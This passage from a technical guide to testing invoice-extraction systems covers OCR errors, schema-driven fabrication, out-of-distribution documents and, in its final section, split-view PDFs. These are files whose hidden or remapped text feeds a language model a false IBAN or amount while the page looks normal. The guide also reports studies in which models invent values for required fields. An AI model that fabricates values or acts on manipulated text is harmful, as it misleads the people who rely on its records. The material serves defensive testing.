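That guess would be right, which makes the habit of guessing hard to spot. If the stain covers a digit of the invoice number instead, the context gives almost no help, and a model that still produces a digit will be wrong about nine times in ten. Most invoice numbers, unlike the IBAN, have no checksum that would catch the error.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested this difference by changing characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic text so that the page no longer showed what a reader of the language would expect. In both languages, the output of all five open-weight VLMs differed more from the displayed text than the output of either of the two traditional OCR systems. An invoice tester can run a similar test by changing one letter in a supplier's name and checking whether the model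 restores the usual spelling.

The difference is a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. A smudged 4 can look like a 9, and classical OCR then returns a plausible 1,490.00. In many pipelines, a language model also reads the OCR transcript and fills the schema, and it may turn "1,4§0.00" into 1440.00 without flagging the change. The error is then visible in the transcript but not in the final record, so testers should save both.

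### The scanner that changed digits

Scanners were producing plausible wrong digits before VLMs existed. In July 2013 David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and found that the copy gave wrong floor areas for some rooms. He noticed only because a room of about 22 square metres was next to a much larger one labelled 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85. Kriesel (2013) explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that OCR was switched off, so the machine was supposed to store only an image.

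The cause was compression. The software cut the page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, stored one from each group and reused it for the others. When it put a small 6 in the same group as an 8, it printed a crisp 8 in place of the 6. A lossless version of the method also stores how each patch differs from its replacement, but Xerox's software seems to have skipped this step. One machine made the same errors on every run, while another made different ones on each of three runs.

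Xerox first advised customers to use a higher quality setting. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at that setting, and on August 12 Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect every compression mode. Xerox had to patch hundreds of thousands of machines. In March 2015 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned JBIG2, the image format involved, for archival use.

A VLM that returned 85 from such a scan would have read it correctly. A confidence score or a sharper image would not help, because the 8 was clear, and no one had forged anything. The error can be detected only by comparing the number with the original paper or with another figure it has to agree with. When testing a whole pipeline that includes scanning, the tester should therefore take the correct values from the original paper, since labels typed from the scan would contain the scanner's mistakes.

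### Low error rates in the Uruguayan archives

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 systems on 175 pages from the microfilm archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Most of the archive is typewritten, and the scans are pure black and white with heavy noise. The researchers measured the *character error rate* (CER), the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text, and the equivalent rate for words. Because the archive is sensitive, they ran only open models on their own computers, so the study has no results for GPT, Claude or Gemini. The general VLMs it tested, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and MiniCPM-V 4.5, are fairly recent.

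| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Gemma 4 | General VLM | 3.27% | 10.06% |
| Surya-OCR | VLM built for OCR | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen is by far the best on a typical page, but its mean is worse than DocTR's because it fails badly on a few pages. Some models skipped large parts of a page. Others began well but then kept repeating the same fragment, often after a long row of dots. Invoices often have rows of dots between an item and its price, so a tester should include some pages with them.

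These collapses raise the error rate, but invented text often barely changes it. The prompt told the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they could not read. In one example, most of the VLMs still wrote plausible words in a region with no recoverable text. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from language patterns and not from the page. In lists of names, some models added people who did not appear in the document. An extra 12-letter name on a 2,000-character page adds only 0.6 percentage points to the CER, but in an archive used for human rights investigations it could place someone where he never was. On a 600-character invoice, one wrong digit in the IBAN gives a CER of only 0.17%.

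Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not count them, so their study does not show how common the errors are. The models replaced people's names and even countries with others of the same type, and in most of the examples the original text was clearly legible. This suggests that damage is not the only cause of fabrication, so a tester should check for invented values on the undamaged control pages too.

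### KIE-HVQA

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by ByteDance employees, presents KIE-HVQA, a benchmark that measures how well models handle partly illegible text. Its 400 test cases cover documents such as identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. Some of the images come from two existing collections, OCRBench and WildReceipt. The team made the rest, which include identity cards, with GPT-4o's image generator and filled them with fictional details. The team then blurred or covered parts of the answers.

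Each character in an answer has its own legibility label, though He and colleagues call the labels pixel-level. For the existing images, one program located the characters and GPT-4o put them in reading order. After the team damaged the images, several models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judged whether each damaged character was still visible. The labels sort characters into three classes. A model should copy a clear character, copy a partly hidden one that a person could still recognise but mark it as damaged, and leave a space for one that nobody could recognise. Models helped decide what counts as legible, and some of them also appear in the results, so it would be worth checking a sample of the labels with human readers.

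The benchmark scores clear characters, damaged characters and the final answer separately. The basic measure divides the edit distance (the fewest single-character changes that turn the model's text into the correct text) by the length of the longer text, then subtracts the result from one. Suppose a stain hides the second 4 of "1,440.00", so the correct output is "1,4 0.00" with a space. If a model puts a 7 there, one of its eight characters is wrong and it scores 0.875, even though the total is off by 30.00. The separate score for damaged characters partly makes up for this, but a payment test should still count the answer as wrong.

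| Model | Clear | Damaged | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' 7B model | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.92 | 21.63 | 26.22 | 24.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.64 | 32.81 | 16.95 | 22.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 20.02 | 24.19 | 20.37 | 21.53 |
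| InternVL3-38B | 13.11 | 19.75 | 12.98 | 15.28 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.83 | 9.03 | 7.68 | 8.18 |
| InternVL3-78B | 6.09 | 8.59 | 6.43 | 7.04 |

The top model is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that He and colleagues trained in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on images of damaged words, with reasoning written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. This stage alone brought the average to 52.20. They then used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how their rewards compare. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and training makes the last two more likely.

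The reward was a weighted sum of the scores for damaged characters, clear characters and the final answer, with a penalty based on character counts. This second stage raised the average to 58.05, which is 27.84 points above GPT-4o. A model rewarded only for clear characters scored 44.15 on damaged ones, compared with 61.34 for the model trained with the full reward.

It is unclear how much of the trained model's 28-point lead comes from better judgement about legibility. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on damaged ones, which makes little sense if the score measures how well a model reads. On an ordinary extraction test in the same paper, GPT-4o scored 163 and the trained model 183, a much smaller gap. I suspect the general models lost many points because they didn't sort characters into the classes the benchmark expects, which the trained model had practised. The training data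 also included part of WildReceipt, one of the benchmark's sources. On the cards, the lead over GPT-4o was 14.5 points, about half the overall figure.

The paper's table also has a row for a "Qwen2.5-VL-8B" with scores identical to the 72B model's. This is probably a copying error, and it leaves the 7B model's starting score uncertain. The newest model He and colleagues tested is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The labelling method is probably more useful to an invoice tester than the ranking of models.

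### Absent and illegible fields

Most schemas use null both for a tax number that the supplier never printed and for one hidden by a coffee stain. The buyer has to ask the supplier for a corrected invoice if the number was never printed, but a clean scan may be enough if it is only hidden. A clerk who sees only "null" can't tell which to request.

Illegible and absent fields test different abilities. The model has to detect when the marks on the page are too poor to read, and when a field is absent, it has to return nothing rather than substitute another value, such as the buyer's tax number or an invented one. A tester can compare the two by making three copies of one invoice, with the seller's tax number intact, covered by a stain, and deleted. A system that returns null for all three is no use, and one that correctly returns null for the deleted number may still guess at the stained one.

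A schema can include a status field for each value, with the options "present", "absent" and "illegible". This lets the model report missing or illegible values, although it may not do so.

### How required fields lead to fabrication

A JSON schema can mark a field as required, meaning that its name must appear in the record. If the gross total is required and must be a number, null is not allowed, and there is no valid way to report that the total is missing. As the model writes, some software blocks any output that would break the schema. Suppose a model gives null a probability of 98% and spreads the other 2% over various numbers. If the software blocks null, those numbers share the whole 100%, and the model returns one of them.

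The guide to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a feature that enforces schemas in this way, says developers must mark every field as required but can make a field effectively optional by allowing null as one of its types. The guide warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured the effect of the reply format on 13 models. In the main test, each model saw a social media post with counts of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves, and had to describe the reaction. Any definite answer was therefore a fabrication. Usman asked for the answer in ordinary prose, in a schema that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, and in a schema with required fields and no such option. These are the shares of fabricated answers for some of the models:

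| Model | Prose | Schema allowing null | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |

Ten of the 13 models fabricated values every time when the fields were required. They could have ignored the schema, because the main test requested it but didn't enforce it. Haiku ignored it in all 40 trials and wrote an explanation in prose instead. In an invoice pipeline, that reply would fail to parse and look like a crash, but it is much safer than a false value. Usman also told six of the models not to infer sentiment, which made no difference for four of them.

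Allowing null stopped GPT-5.5 from fabricating values and nearly stopped Opus. It had little effect on the nine open-weight models, which still fabricated values 60% to 100% of the time. Developers should therefore allow null in every field that can be empty, then test whether their chosen model ever returns it.

The type of field also matters. In a second test, GPT-5.5 was given support calls that nobody had transcribed. When it had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, it invented one in 20 of 20 trials. When asked for a quotation from the customer, it wrote in all 20 trials that none was available, because a text field has room for such a remark. On an invoice, a currency chosen from a list is like the mood field, and the supplier's name is like the quotation field. Amounts and dates probably behave like the list, since they leave no room for a remark either, but Usman did not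 test them. The inputs were short synthetic texts, not page images, and describing a crowd's mood is a looser task than copying a tax number. The 100% figure shows how strong the pressure can be, but it is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 would invent a tax number.

Lists of line items have a similar problem when the schema sets a minimum length. Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open-weight models the same documents with and without a minimum of one, three or five entries. Of the lists that a model got exactly right with no minimum, 35.2% gained extra entries when the schema required more than the document contained. Most of the padding was real text from the document, and about half of the padded lists passed a check that every entry occurs in the source. On an invoice with two items, for example, a model could reach a minimum of three by listing the delivery address or the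 subtotal as a product, and searching the page for that text would not reveal the error. An invoice for a single item is valid, so the schema should not require more than one.

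## Documents unlike the training data

A sharp, complete page can still cause errors if it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training documents. The two kinds of *distribution shift* that matter here call for opposite responses.

Some unfamiliar documents are of a known type but arrive in a new form. A new supplier's invoice may print the gross total at the top of the page and call it "Amount payable", but the system should still read it. Other documents are of a type the system does not support, such as a court summons sent to the accounts department by mistake. The summons may show names, dates and a sum of money, but the system should decline it by returning no invoice record and passing the file to a person.

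Let *Y* be the set of supported types, *x* a page and *y* its true type. In the first case, *y* is in *Y*, but p(*x* | *y*), the distribution of pages of that type, has changed since training. In the second case, *y* is outside *Y*, so every type the system could choose is wrong.

A system that declines every new layout is safe but slow, because a clerk has to handle the invoices from each new supplier. A system that reads everything will eventually pay a document that isn't a bill. A tester needs both new invoices and unsupported documents, because testing only with new invoices favours the system that reads everything, while testing only with unsupported documents favours the one that declines new layouts.

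### Four borderline documents

Some documents are hard to place in either group. Here are four that a tester could send to a system built for invoices:

| Document | Possible error | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Credit note | The buyer pays an amount it should deduct | Read it as a credit if the system supports credit notes, otherwise decline |
| Pro-forma invoice | The buyer pays now and again when the real invoice arrives | Label it as pro-forma and keep it out of normal payment |
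| Bank statement sent as an invoice | The closing balance becomes the gross total | Decline |
| Two invoices in one file | One record mixes values from both | Split the file or send it to a person |

A credit note reduces what the buyer owes. Suppose the supplier in the running example takes back some goods and issues a credit note for 240.00. The buyer now owes 1,200.00, but if the system books the credit note as a second invoice, the buyer pays 1,680.00, which is 480.00 too much. This can happen even if the system copies every character correctly, because some suppliers print the amount without a minus sign and only the title shows that it is a credit. Lonkar lists the meaning of signs on credit notes among the priorities for testing. Testers should try credit notes that show the amount with a minus sign, in parentheses, and with no mark, so that only the title identifies the credit.

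A supplier sends a pro-forma invoice before the sale is final, and it may differ from the later invoice only in one word and the number. Because the numbers differ, a simple duplicate check may miss the second payment. Some companies pay in advance against a pro-forma invoice, so the tester has to ask the finance department how the system should handle one.

A bank statement has a company name, an IBAN, dates and amounts, so a system could fill most of an invoice schema with values that really are on the page. A file containing two invoices tests something different, because each invoice is familiar but the file breaks the assumption of one invoice per file. The test is harder when both invoices come from the same supplier, because they look more like one long invoice. The control is a single two-page invoice, which the system should not split.

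The schema needs a way to report unsupported document types. If the only options are "invoice" and "credit note", the model has to misclassify a bank statement, much as it can end up inventing a tax number when that field is required. Adding "other" gives it a correct option. Lonkar recommends sending documents with unsupported types or unrecognised currencies to review or quarantine.

### RVL-CDIP-N and RVL-CDIP-O

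In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) tested the two responses separately in classifiers, which assign a page to a type but extract no fields. These classifiers are usually trained on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 greyscale pages in 16 types, including invoices, letters and memos. All the pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and none is later than 2006.

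The team collected newer documents from web searches and from DocumentCloud, a public repository with many government and legal papers. RVL-CDIP-N contains 1,002 documents from 12 of the known types, because the team could not find enough examples of the others, such as file folders. RVL-CDIP-O contains 3,415 documents of types not in the original set, including court documents, sheet music and schedules. The team took the first page of each document and converted it to greyscale at the same size as the original images.

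They then tested six classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP. The last two columns below give the AUROC, here the probability that a random document of a known type gets a higher confidence score than a random document from RVL-CDIP-O.

| Classifier | Accuracy on RVL-CDIP | Accuracy on N | AUROC, RVL-CDIP and O | AUROC, N and O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 93.3% | 78.6% | 0.894 | 0.728 |
| VGG-16 | 90.5% | 66.8% | 0.881 | 0.649 |
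| GoogLeNet | 87.1% | 60.2% | 0.838 | 0.592 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 59.8% | 0.849 | 0.581 |
| AlexNet | 88.5% | 56.7% | 0.871 | 0.620 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 88.7% | 55.6% | 0.842 | 0.620 |

Larson and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as roughly 15–30%. The loss ranges from about 15 percentage points for DiT to 33 for LayoutLMv2. The set has only 57 invoices. DiT recognised 86% of them, and LayoutLMv2 recognised a third.

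Accuracy may have dropped because the classifiers had come to rely on scanner noise. Most of the newer documents were created on a computer and lack it. The team tested this explanation by adding artificial scanner noise to the newer documents. If it were right, accuracy should have recovered, but it hardly changed for most of the models, and DiT's fell to 70.6%.

To measure how well the classifiers could decline, the team had to use confidence scores, because none of the models had an "unknown" option. A classifier computes a number *z* for each type and converts these numbers into shares with the softmax formula:

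s_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The shares for the 16 document types add up to 1 even for a page of sheet music, so some type always gets a share of at least 1/16, and often much more. A system can decline a page if its largest share is below a chosen threshold.

This seems to work fairly well when the known documents are the old tobacco pages, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.89. When the known documents come from RVL-CDIP-N, the AUROCs fall to between 0.58 and 0.73, although the unknown documents are the same. This is probably because the tobacco pages are old scans and the unknown documents are mostly modern files, so a model can separate them by age without recognising their types. The AUROCs for a second confidence score, called energy, fall in the same way. An invoice test would have this flaw if it compared invoices from regular suppliers with statements from banks the system had never encountered,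 so both groups should come from unfamiliar issuers.

These 2022 results are weak evidence of how well a current VLM would read the same pages. The classifiers shrank every page to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves a 2 mm digit on an A4 page about one and a half pixels high. LayoutLMv2 also received OCR text, but the other five received only the image, which at that size shows only the general shape of the page.

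Larson and Leach (2026) found in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that about 10.5% of the original benchmark's labels are wrong and that 35.2% of its test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which makes the starting accuracies hard to interpret. They also found that models using only images lost between 14 and 28 points on documents from other sources, while text models lost 3 or 4. Image-only models may well lose more than text models on unfamiliar invoices too, because wording probably varies less between suppliers than appearance does.

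### Do-GOOD and the limits of generated variety

A year after the first of these studies, He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Do-GOOD*, tested a task closer to field extraction, in which a model labels the words on a form as headers, questions or answers. They changed the text, for example by deleting characters or swapping in lookalike letters, and changed the layout by merging or moving blocks of text. They also edited some forms by hand and collected 50 real forms that looked different from the training set. These are the F1 scores of LayoutLMv3, one of the five models they tested:

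| Test forms | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original test set | 90.29 |
| Automatic text changes | 86.82 |
| Automatic layout changes | 84.95 |
| Changes by hand | 73.25 |
| Real forms that looked different | 57.88 |

The real forms hurt performance far more than the automatic changes, even though they came from the same tobacco archive as the training forms. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 50 real forms, and the team chose them for being different. LayoutLMv3 is also an old design now. Still, a tester who only moves boxes around on known invoices would probably get too favourable a result, and should include some real invoices from new suppliers.

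### NoveltySet

*Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) tested a small vision-language model on unfamiliar pages and measured how unfamiliar they were. Its NoveltySet is a private collection of more than 10,000 human-annotated pages, chosen because their structures differ from those in the training data.

A vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numbers, represented each page as a list of 576 numbers. A simple classifier, a linear support vector machine, then learned to predict from these numbers whether a page came from the training data or from NoveltySet. It reached an F1 of 0.99, whereas it would have done no better than guessing if the two sets had been alike.

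Their other measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here *x* and *x′* are training pages, *y* and *y′* are NoveltySet pages, and *k* is a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical representations. If the sets are alike, pages resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the MMD is zero. El Hachem and colleagues obtained an MMD of 0.512.

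Both measures show that the sets differ, but not how. A classifier might separate them by page size or image sharpness, which may have little to do with how hard a page is to read. A tester using this method on invoices should first try it on two random halves of the training set, where the classifier should do no better than chance. The tester should then look at some of the pages the classifier separates most easily.

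The model in the experiment, granite-docling-258M, converts a page image into structured text. In the two-stage version, a separate detector first finds regions such as paragraphs, tables and footers. Software adds their types and coordinates to the prompt, and granite-docling uses them as a guide when it processes the whole page.

| Model and pages | Precision | Recall | F1 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
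| One stage, familiar pages | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Two stages, familiar pages | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| One stage, NoveltySet | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Two stages, NoveltySet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

The one-stage model's precision on NoveltySet was already 0.94, so most of what it wrote was correct, but it left out about three quarters of the text. The team hypothesizes that a model has to locate a region before it can read it, and that a small model often fails to locate regions in a strange layout. The two-stage model also had additional training, so the map may not account for all of the improvement. The team tested maps with shuffled or missing regions only on familiar pages, where having a map makes little difference anyway. They report no NoveltySet results for any larger VLM, which might not need a map.

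These scores measure how well the model converts a page into Markdown, a text format with simple marks for headings and tables. Better conversion should help field extraction, because a later program can't extract an IBAN from a transcript that omits it. But at a recall of 0.90, the model still leaves out about 15 words of a 150-word invoice, and the average does not show whether the gross total is one of them. The edit distance of 0.39 is also still worse than on familiar pages. A high F1 with a poor edit distance suggests that many of the right words are in a different order or have the wrong markup. On an invoice, that could separate 1,440.00 from its label.

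To measure how much the two-stage design helps with invoices, a tester would have to feed both transcripts to the same extraction model and count the correct fields. The NoveltySet results also don't show whether a model returns null for blank fields or declines an unsupported document.

### Holding out suppliers, templates and dates

Setting aside a random 20% of a company's invoices is the simplest way to make a test set, but it gives almost no information about performance on new suppliers, because most of the test invoices come from suppliers that are also in the training set. If a supplier sent only three invoices and one is in the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the other two is in the training set. For suppliers with dozens of invoices, it is practically certain.

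Lonkar extends the rule of keeping a supplier's invoices on one side of the split to documents that share an account or a family of templates. He also asks for separate results on known and new templates. Suppliers and templates are different things, because many suppliers use the same accounting program and some redesign their invoices. A tester can therefore report four groups:

| Supplier | Template | Typical case |
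|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Next month's bill from a regular supplier |
| Known | New | A regular supplier redesigns its invoice |
| New | Known | A new supplier uses common accounting software |
| New | New | A foreign supplier with its own design |

Gómez and Sánchez tested language models on Spanish electricity invoices with a kind of layout missing from the prompt. They gave the models three examples with tabular layouts, then tested them on three templates with scattered columns. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a precision of 95.24% and Mistral-small 91.50%, well above the older classifier's 67.20% on new templates. The comparison is loose because the classifier was tested on a different template. The models also received text from synthetic invoices instead of page images. For both models, about 4% of the field labels had a precision below 50%.

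A split by date uses older invoices for development and newer ones for the test, as in real use. It can reveal problems with a new tax rate or a redesigned template. It can also expose a model like Patel and colleagues' cheque reader, which had learned only 2024 dates. Most of the newer invoices will come from regular suppliers, so the test with new suppliers is still needed.

The tester should then look for near-duplicates. A monthly bill may differ from the previous one only in its number, date and amounts. One simple method is to replace every digit with a zero and compare the results, since two such bills then become identical. OCR errors will hide some matches, so it helps to compare the page images as well. Each group of near-duplicates should stay on one side of the split.

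A model can also learn to get its answers from stamps and codes on the page. Larson and Leach found identification codes from the tobacco lawsuits on 92% of RVL-CDIP pages. A classifier that received only features of these codes got 69% of the document types right, and a leading model's score fell 11 points when they removed the codes. A buyer's mail room may stamp a supplier number on every invoice it receives. An extraction model trained on those pages could learn to get the supplier's name from the stamp, and would then fail on an unstamped invoice that arrived by email.

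### Languages, currencies and taxes

Yashwant and colleagues advise reporting results separately by language, by currency and for new supplier templates. But if a French invoice fails, the cause could be the language, the layout or the number format. The tester can separate these causes by producing versions of the example invoice that differ in only one respect.

Translating an invoice should not change the extracted amounts or IBAN. Changing the currency should alter only the currency field, but the symbol may not be enough to identify the currency. "$" could mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars, and "kr" could mean Danish or Norwegian kroner or Swedish kronor. If nothing else on the page identifies the currency, the system should report it as ambiguous.

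Tax rules can change which values an invoice should contain. On many sales between businesses in different EU countries, the supplier charges no VAT and the buyer accounts for it. The example invoice would then show 1,200.00 as both the net and gross total, and any 240.00 of tax in the model's output would be fabricated. An Indian invoice may show central and state tax on separate lines, so a schema with a single tax field needs a rule for adding them. Date formats also vary by country, so 03/04/2026 is April 3 in London and March 4 in New York.

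### Two readings of "1.234"

A point separates whole numbers from decimals in the United States and Britain but usually separates thousands in Germany and Spain, so "1.234" can mean either a little more than one or one thousand two hundred and thirty-four.

JSON always uses a point for decimals, which adds to the risk of misreading numbers that use a point to separate thousands. If a German invoice shows a gross total of "1.234" and the model copies those characters into a number field, the JSON is valid but the value is 1.234 instead of 1234. The longer form "1.234,00" is safer because it is not a valid JSON number, so the model has to convert it.

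Other amounts on the page usually settle the question. These are some cases for a test:

| Printed amount | Other evidence on the page | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.234 | Another amount reads 56,78 | 1234.00 |
| 1.234 | A fuel price per litre, beside amounts such as 56.78 | 1.234 |
| KWD 1.234 | Kuwaiti dinars, all amounts with three decimals | 1.234 |
| EUR 1.234 | None | Ambiguous, send to a person |

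The third case is useful because the Kuwaiti dinar has 1,000 subunits, so its prices normally have three decimals. A rule that treats three digits after a point as thousands would read one dinar, written 1.000, as a thousand.

Checking the arithmetic only sometimes shows whether a point marks thousands or decimals. Suppose the example invoice shows a net of "1.200", tax of "240" and a gross of "1.440". The sum works if the points mark thousands but fails if they mark decimals, because 1.2 plus 240 is 241.2. On an invoice five times as large, the amounts are "6.000", "1.200" and "7.200", which add up under both readings. A system that chooses the wrong one will pay 7.20 instead of 7,200.00, and the sum will still pass validation.

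Lonkar's solution is to store the printed text and the converted value separately, together with the convention used for the conversion. A reviewer can then tell whether the model misread the characters or misinterpreted them. The supplier's country is a weak basis for choosing the convention, since a German company may use English number formats on invoices to American customers.

### What is unfamiliar to a general VLM

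A tester who trains a model knows which templates were in the training data, but a tester who rents a VLM usually knows only which documents went into the prompt or the fine-tuning. Gómez and Sánchez's held-out templates were not in the prompt, but their designs came from real bills by large Spanish energy companies such as Iberdrola and Endesa, and Gemini's training data may well have included similar bills.

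In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B, a vision language model from Meta, on 1,600 pages from RVL-CDIP. They then tested it on RVL-CDIP and the supposedly unfamiliar RVL-CDIP-N. With ordinary fine-tuning, it classified 85.62% of the RVL-CDIP pages and 94.23% of the RVL-CDIP-N pages correctly. With reinforcement learning, it classified 77.50% and 96.21% correctly. The classifiers of 2022 had all done much worse on RVL-CDIP-N.

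Jungo and Fischer note that documents in RVL-CDIP-N are available on the internet, so some may have been in Llama's original training data. The new pages may also be easier, because most are clean digital files and Larson and colleagues deliberately chose clear examples of each type. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. The NoveltySet method doesn't help either, because it needs a sample of the training pages for comparison.

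A private invoice issued after the VLM's release can't have been in its training data, but the invoice's template may have been if the supplier uses popular software. A tester can get closer to real novelty by designing new layouts, though the Do-GOOD results suggest that artificial variety may be easier for models to handle than real variety. "Absent from our prompts and fine-tuning data" describes such documents more accurately than "unseen by the model". If a company only wants to know how the system will handle its next new supplier, error rates on recent invoices from new suppliers are more direct evidence, whatever the model's training data contained.

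## Files that show the model a different text from the page

An invoice from a regular supplier, on a known template, can still mislead an extraction system if the file holds one text for people and another for software. Suppose a criminal intercepts the example invoice and sends the buyer an altered copy. The page still shows the supplier's IBAN, so a clerk who opens the file sees nothing wrong, but the text that software extracts contains the criminal's IBAN. The extraction model copies that IBAN, the checksum passes because the account is real, and 1,440.00 goes to the criminal.

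Researchers call such a file a *split-view PDF*. The model reads its input correctly, but the record doesn't match the page because the error happened during ingestion, before the model received anything.

### Why a PDF has two texts

A PDF viewer draws a page by reading a list of character codes with their positions and looking up each code's shape in a font. Software that extracts text for searching or copying looks up the same codes in a different table, which gives the letter each code stands for. The PDF standard does not require the letters to match the shapes. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the separation is deliberate, because it keeps documents searchable and accessible when they use unusual fonts. If the table is missing, extraction software has to infer the letters, for example from the names a font gives to its shapes, and different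 programs can produce different texts from the same file.

Researchers exploited this well before language models were used to read invoices. In *PDF Mirage* (2017), Markwood, Shen and colleagues manipulated fonts so that people saw one text and online services extracted another. They attacked plagiarism detectors, search indexes and software that assigns academic papers to reviewers. These services could have read the page with OCR but avoided it because it required more processing. In slides about the work, they also observed that people tend to trust PDFs because common programs cannot edit them.

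### Four ways for the texts to differ

Liu and Ming found 25 *extraction gaps*, which are repeatable differences between the page and the extracted text, and sorted them into four families.

| Family | Gaps | What happens | Possible effect on the example invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file declares a text that differs from the visible characters | The page shows 1,440.00 and the extractor returns 7,440.00 |
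| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that is invisible on the page | A second IBAN appears in the extracted text |
| Reading order | 3 | The extractor returns visible words in a different order | The tax amount follows the label "Gross total" |
| Font decoding | 8 | The extractor guesses characters from incomplete font data | The characters of the invoice number change places |

Only the second family needs invisible text, so a filter that looks for hidden text finds nothing to remove in the other three. Font decoding can be especially hard to notice. In one test, the page showed "ABC" and some programs extracted "CAB", so a check that only counts characters would not detect the difference.

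Liu and Ming state two requirements for safe extraction. Both concern material claims, which are claims that would change the answer the task requires if they were added, removed or contradicted. *Soundness* means that the extracted text contains no material claim that is absent from what a person can see in the document or contradicts it. *Completeness* means that the extracted text omits no material claim that a person can see in the document.

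The extracted text of an invoice can omit the supplier's slogan, but not the title "Credit note". The criminal's copy of the example invoice breaks both requirements, since its extracted text adds a false account and omits the true one. A tester should check the two requirements separately, because an extractor that discards everything suspicious can add nothing false and still lose the gross total.

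### Sixteen programs and seven services

Liu and Ming had a language model go through a machine-readable version of the PDF standard and propose places where programs might disagree. This produced 532 groups of test files. In 154 groups, at least two programs gave different results, and in 72 of those the extracted text differed. Liu and Ming merged groups with the same cause and checked that the page still looked normal, which left the 25 gaps. They found no counterpart for 14 of these in earlier work on PDFs and language models.

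Liu and Ming first ran a harmless one-page file for each gap through 16 PDF processing stacks, which are programs or chains of programs that turn a PDF into text. Ten of the stacks can also draw the page, which let them compare the text each one extracted with the page it drew. Every gap worked in at least one stack. Adobe Acrobat did best of the ten, with 9 working gaps, and the open-source library Pdfium did worst, with 22. Acrobat's figure makes it look slightly better than it is, because it failed to export any text for several other files.

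The second experiment tested seven commercial services in March 2026. The files were short documents such as news stories, and the prompts asked for a summary or a brief answer. The false text was always a plain claim, never an instruction. Liu and Ming submitted each file ten times and counted a gap as exposed if the service repeated the false claim at least once. They did not count summaries that only warned about hidden text. The one-in-ten threshold favored the attacker, but it made little difference here because 161 of the 169 successful combinations of service, gap and task worked at least eight times out of ten.

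The number of exposed gaps ranged from 12 to 21 per service. In 1,260 runs on matched controls, no service produced the false claim. The controls came from only 36 combinations of gap and task, so the runs amount to far fewer than 1,260 independent trials. Still, the contrast leaves little doubt that the gaps caused the false answers.

This table gives the number of exposed gaps, out of 25, for each service's API (the interface that other software uses) and for its web chat:

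| Service | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

The two Qwen figures come from different models, Qwen-Long and Qwen 3.5. Most of the other models in the table now have successors (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), and Google announced Gemini 4 in September 2026. The exact counts are out of date, but newer models are not necessarily safer, because most of the differences come from the software that prepares the file for the model.

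### Why the route matters more than the model

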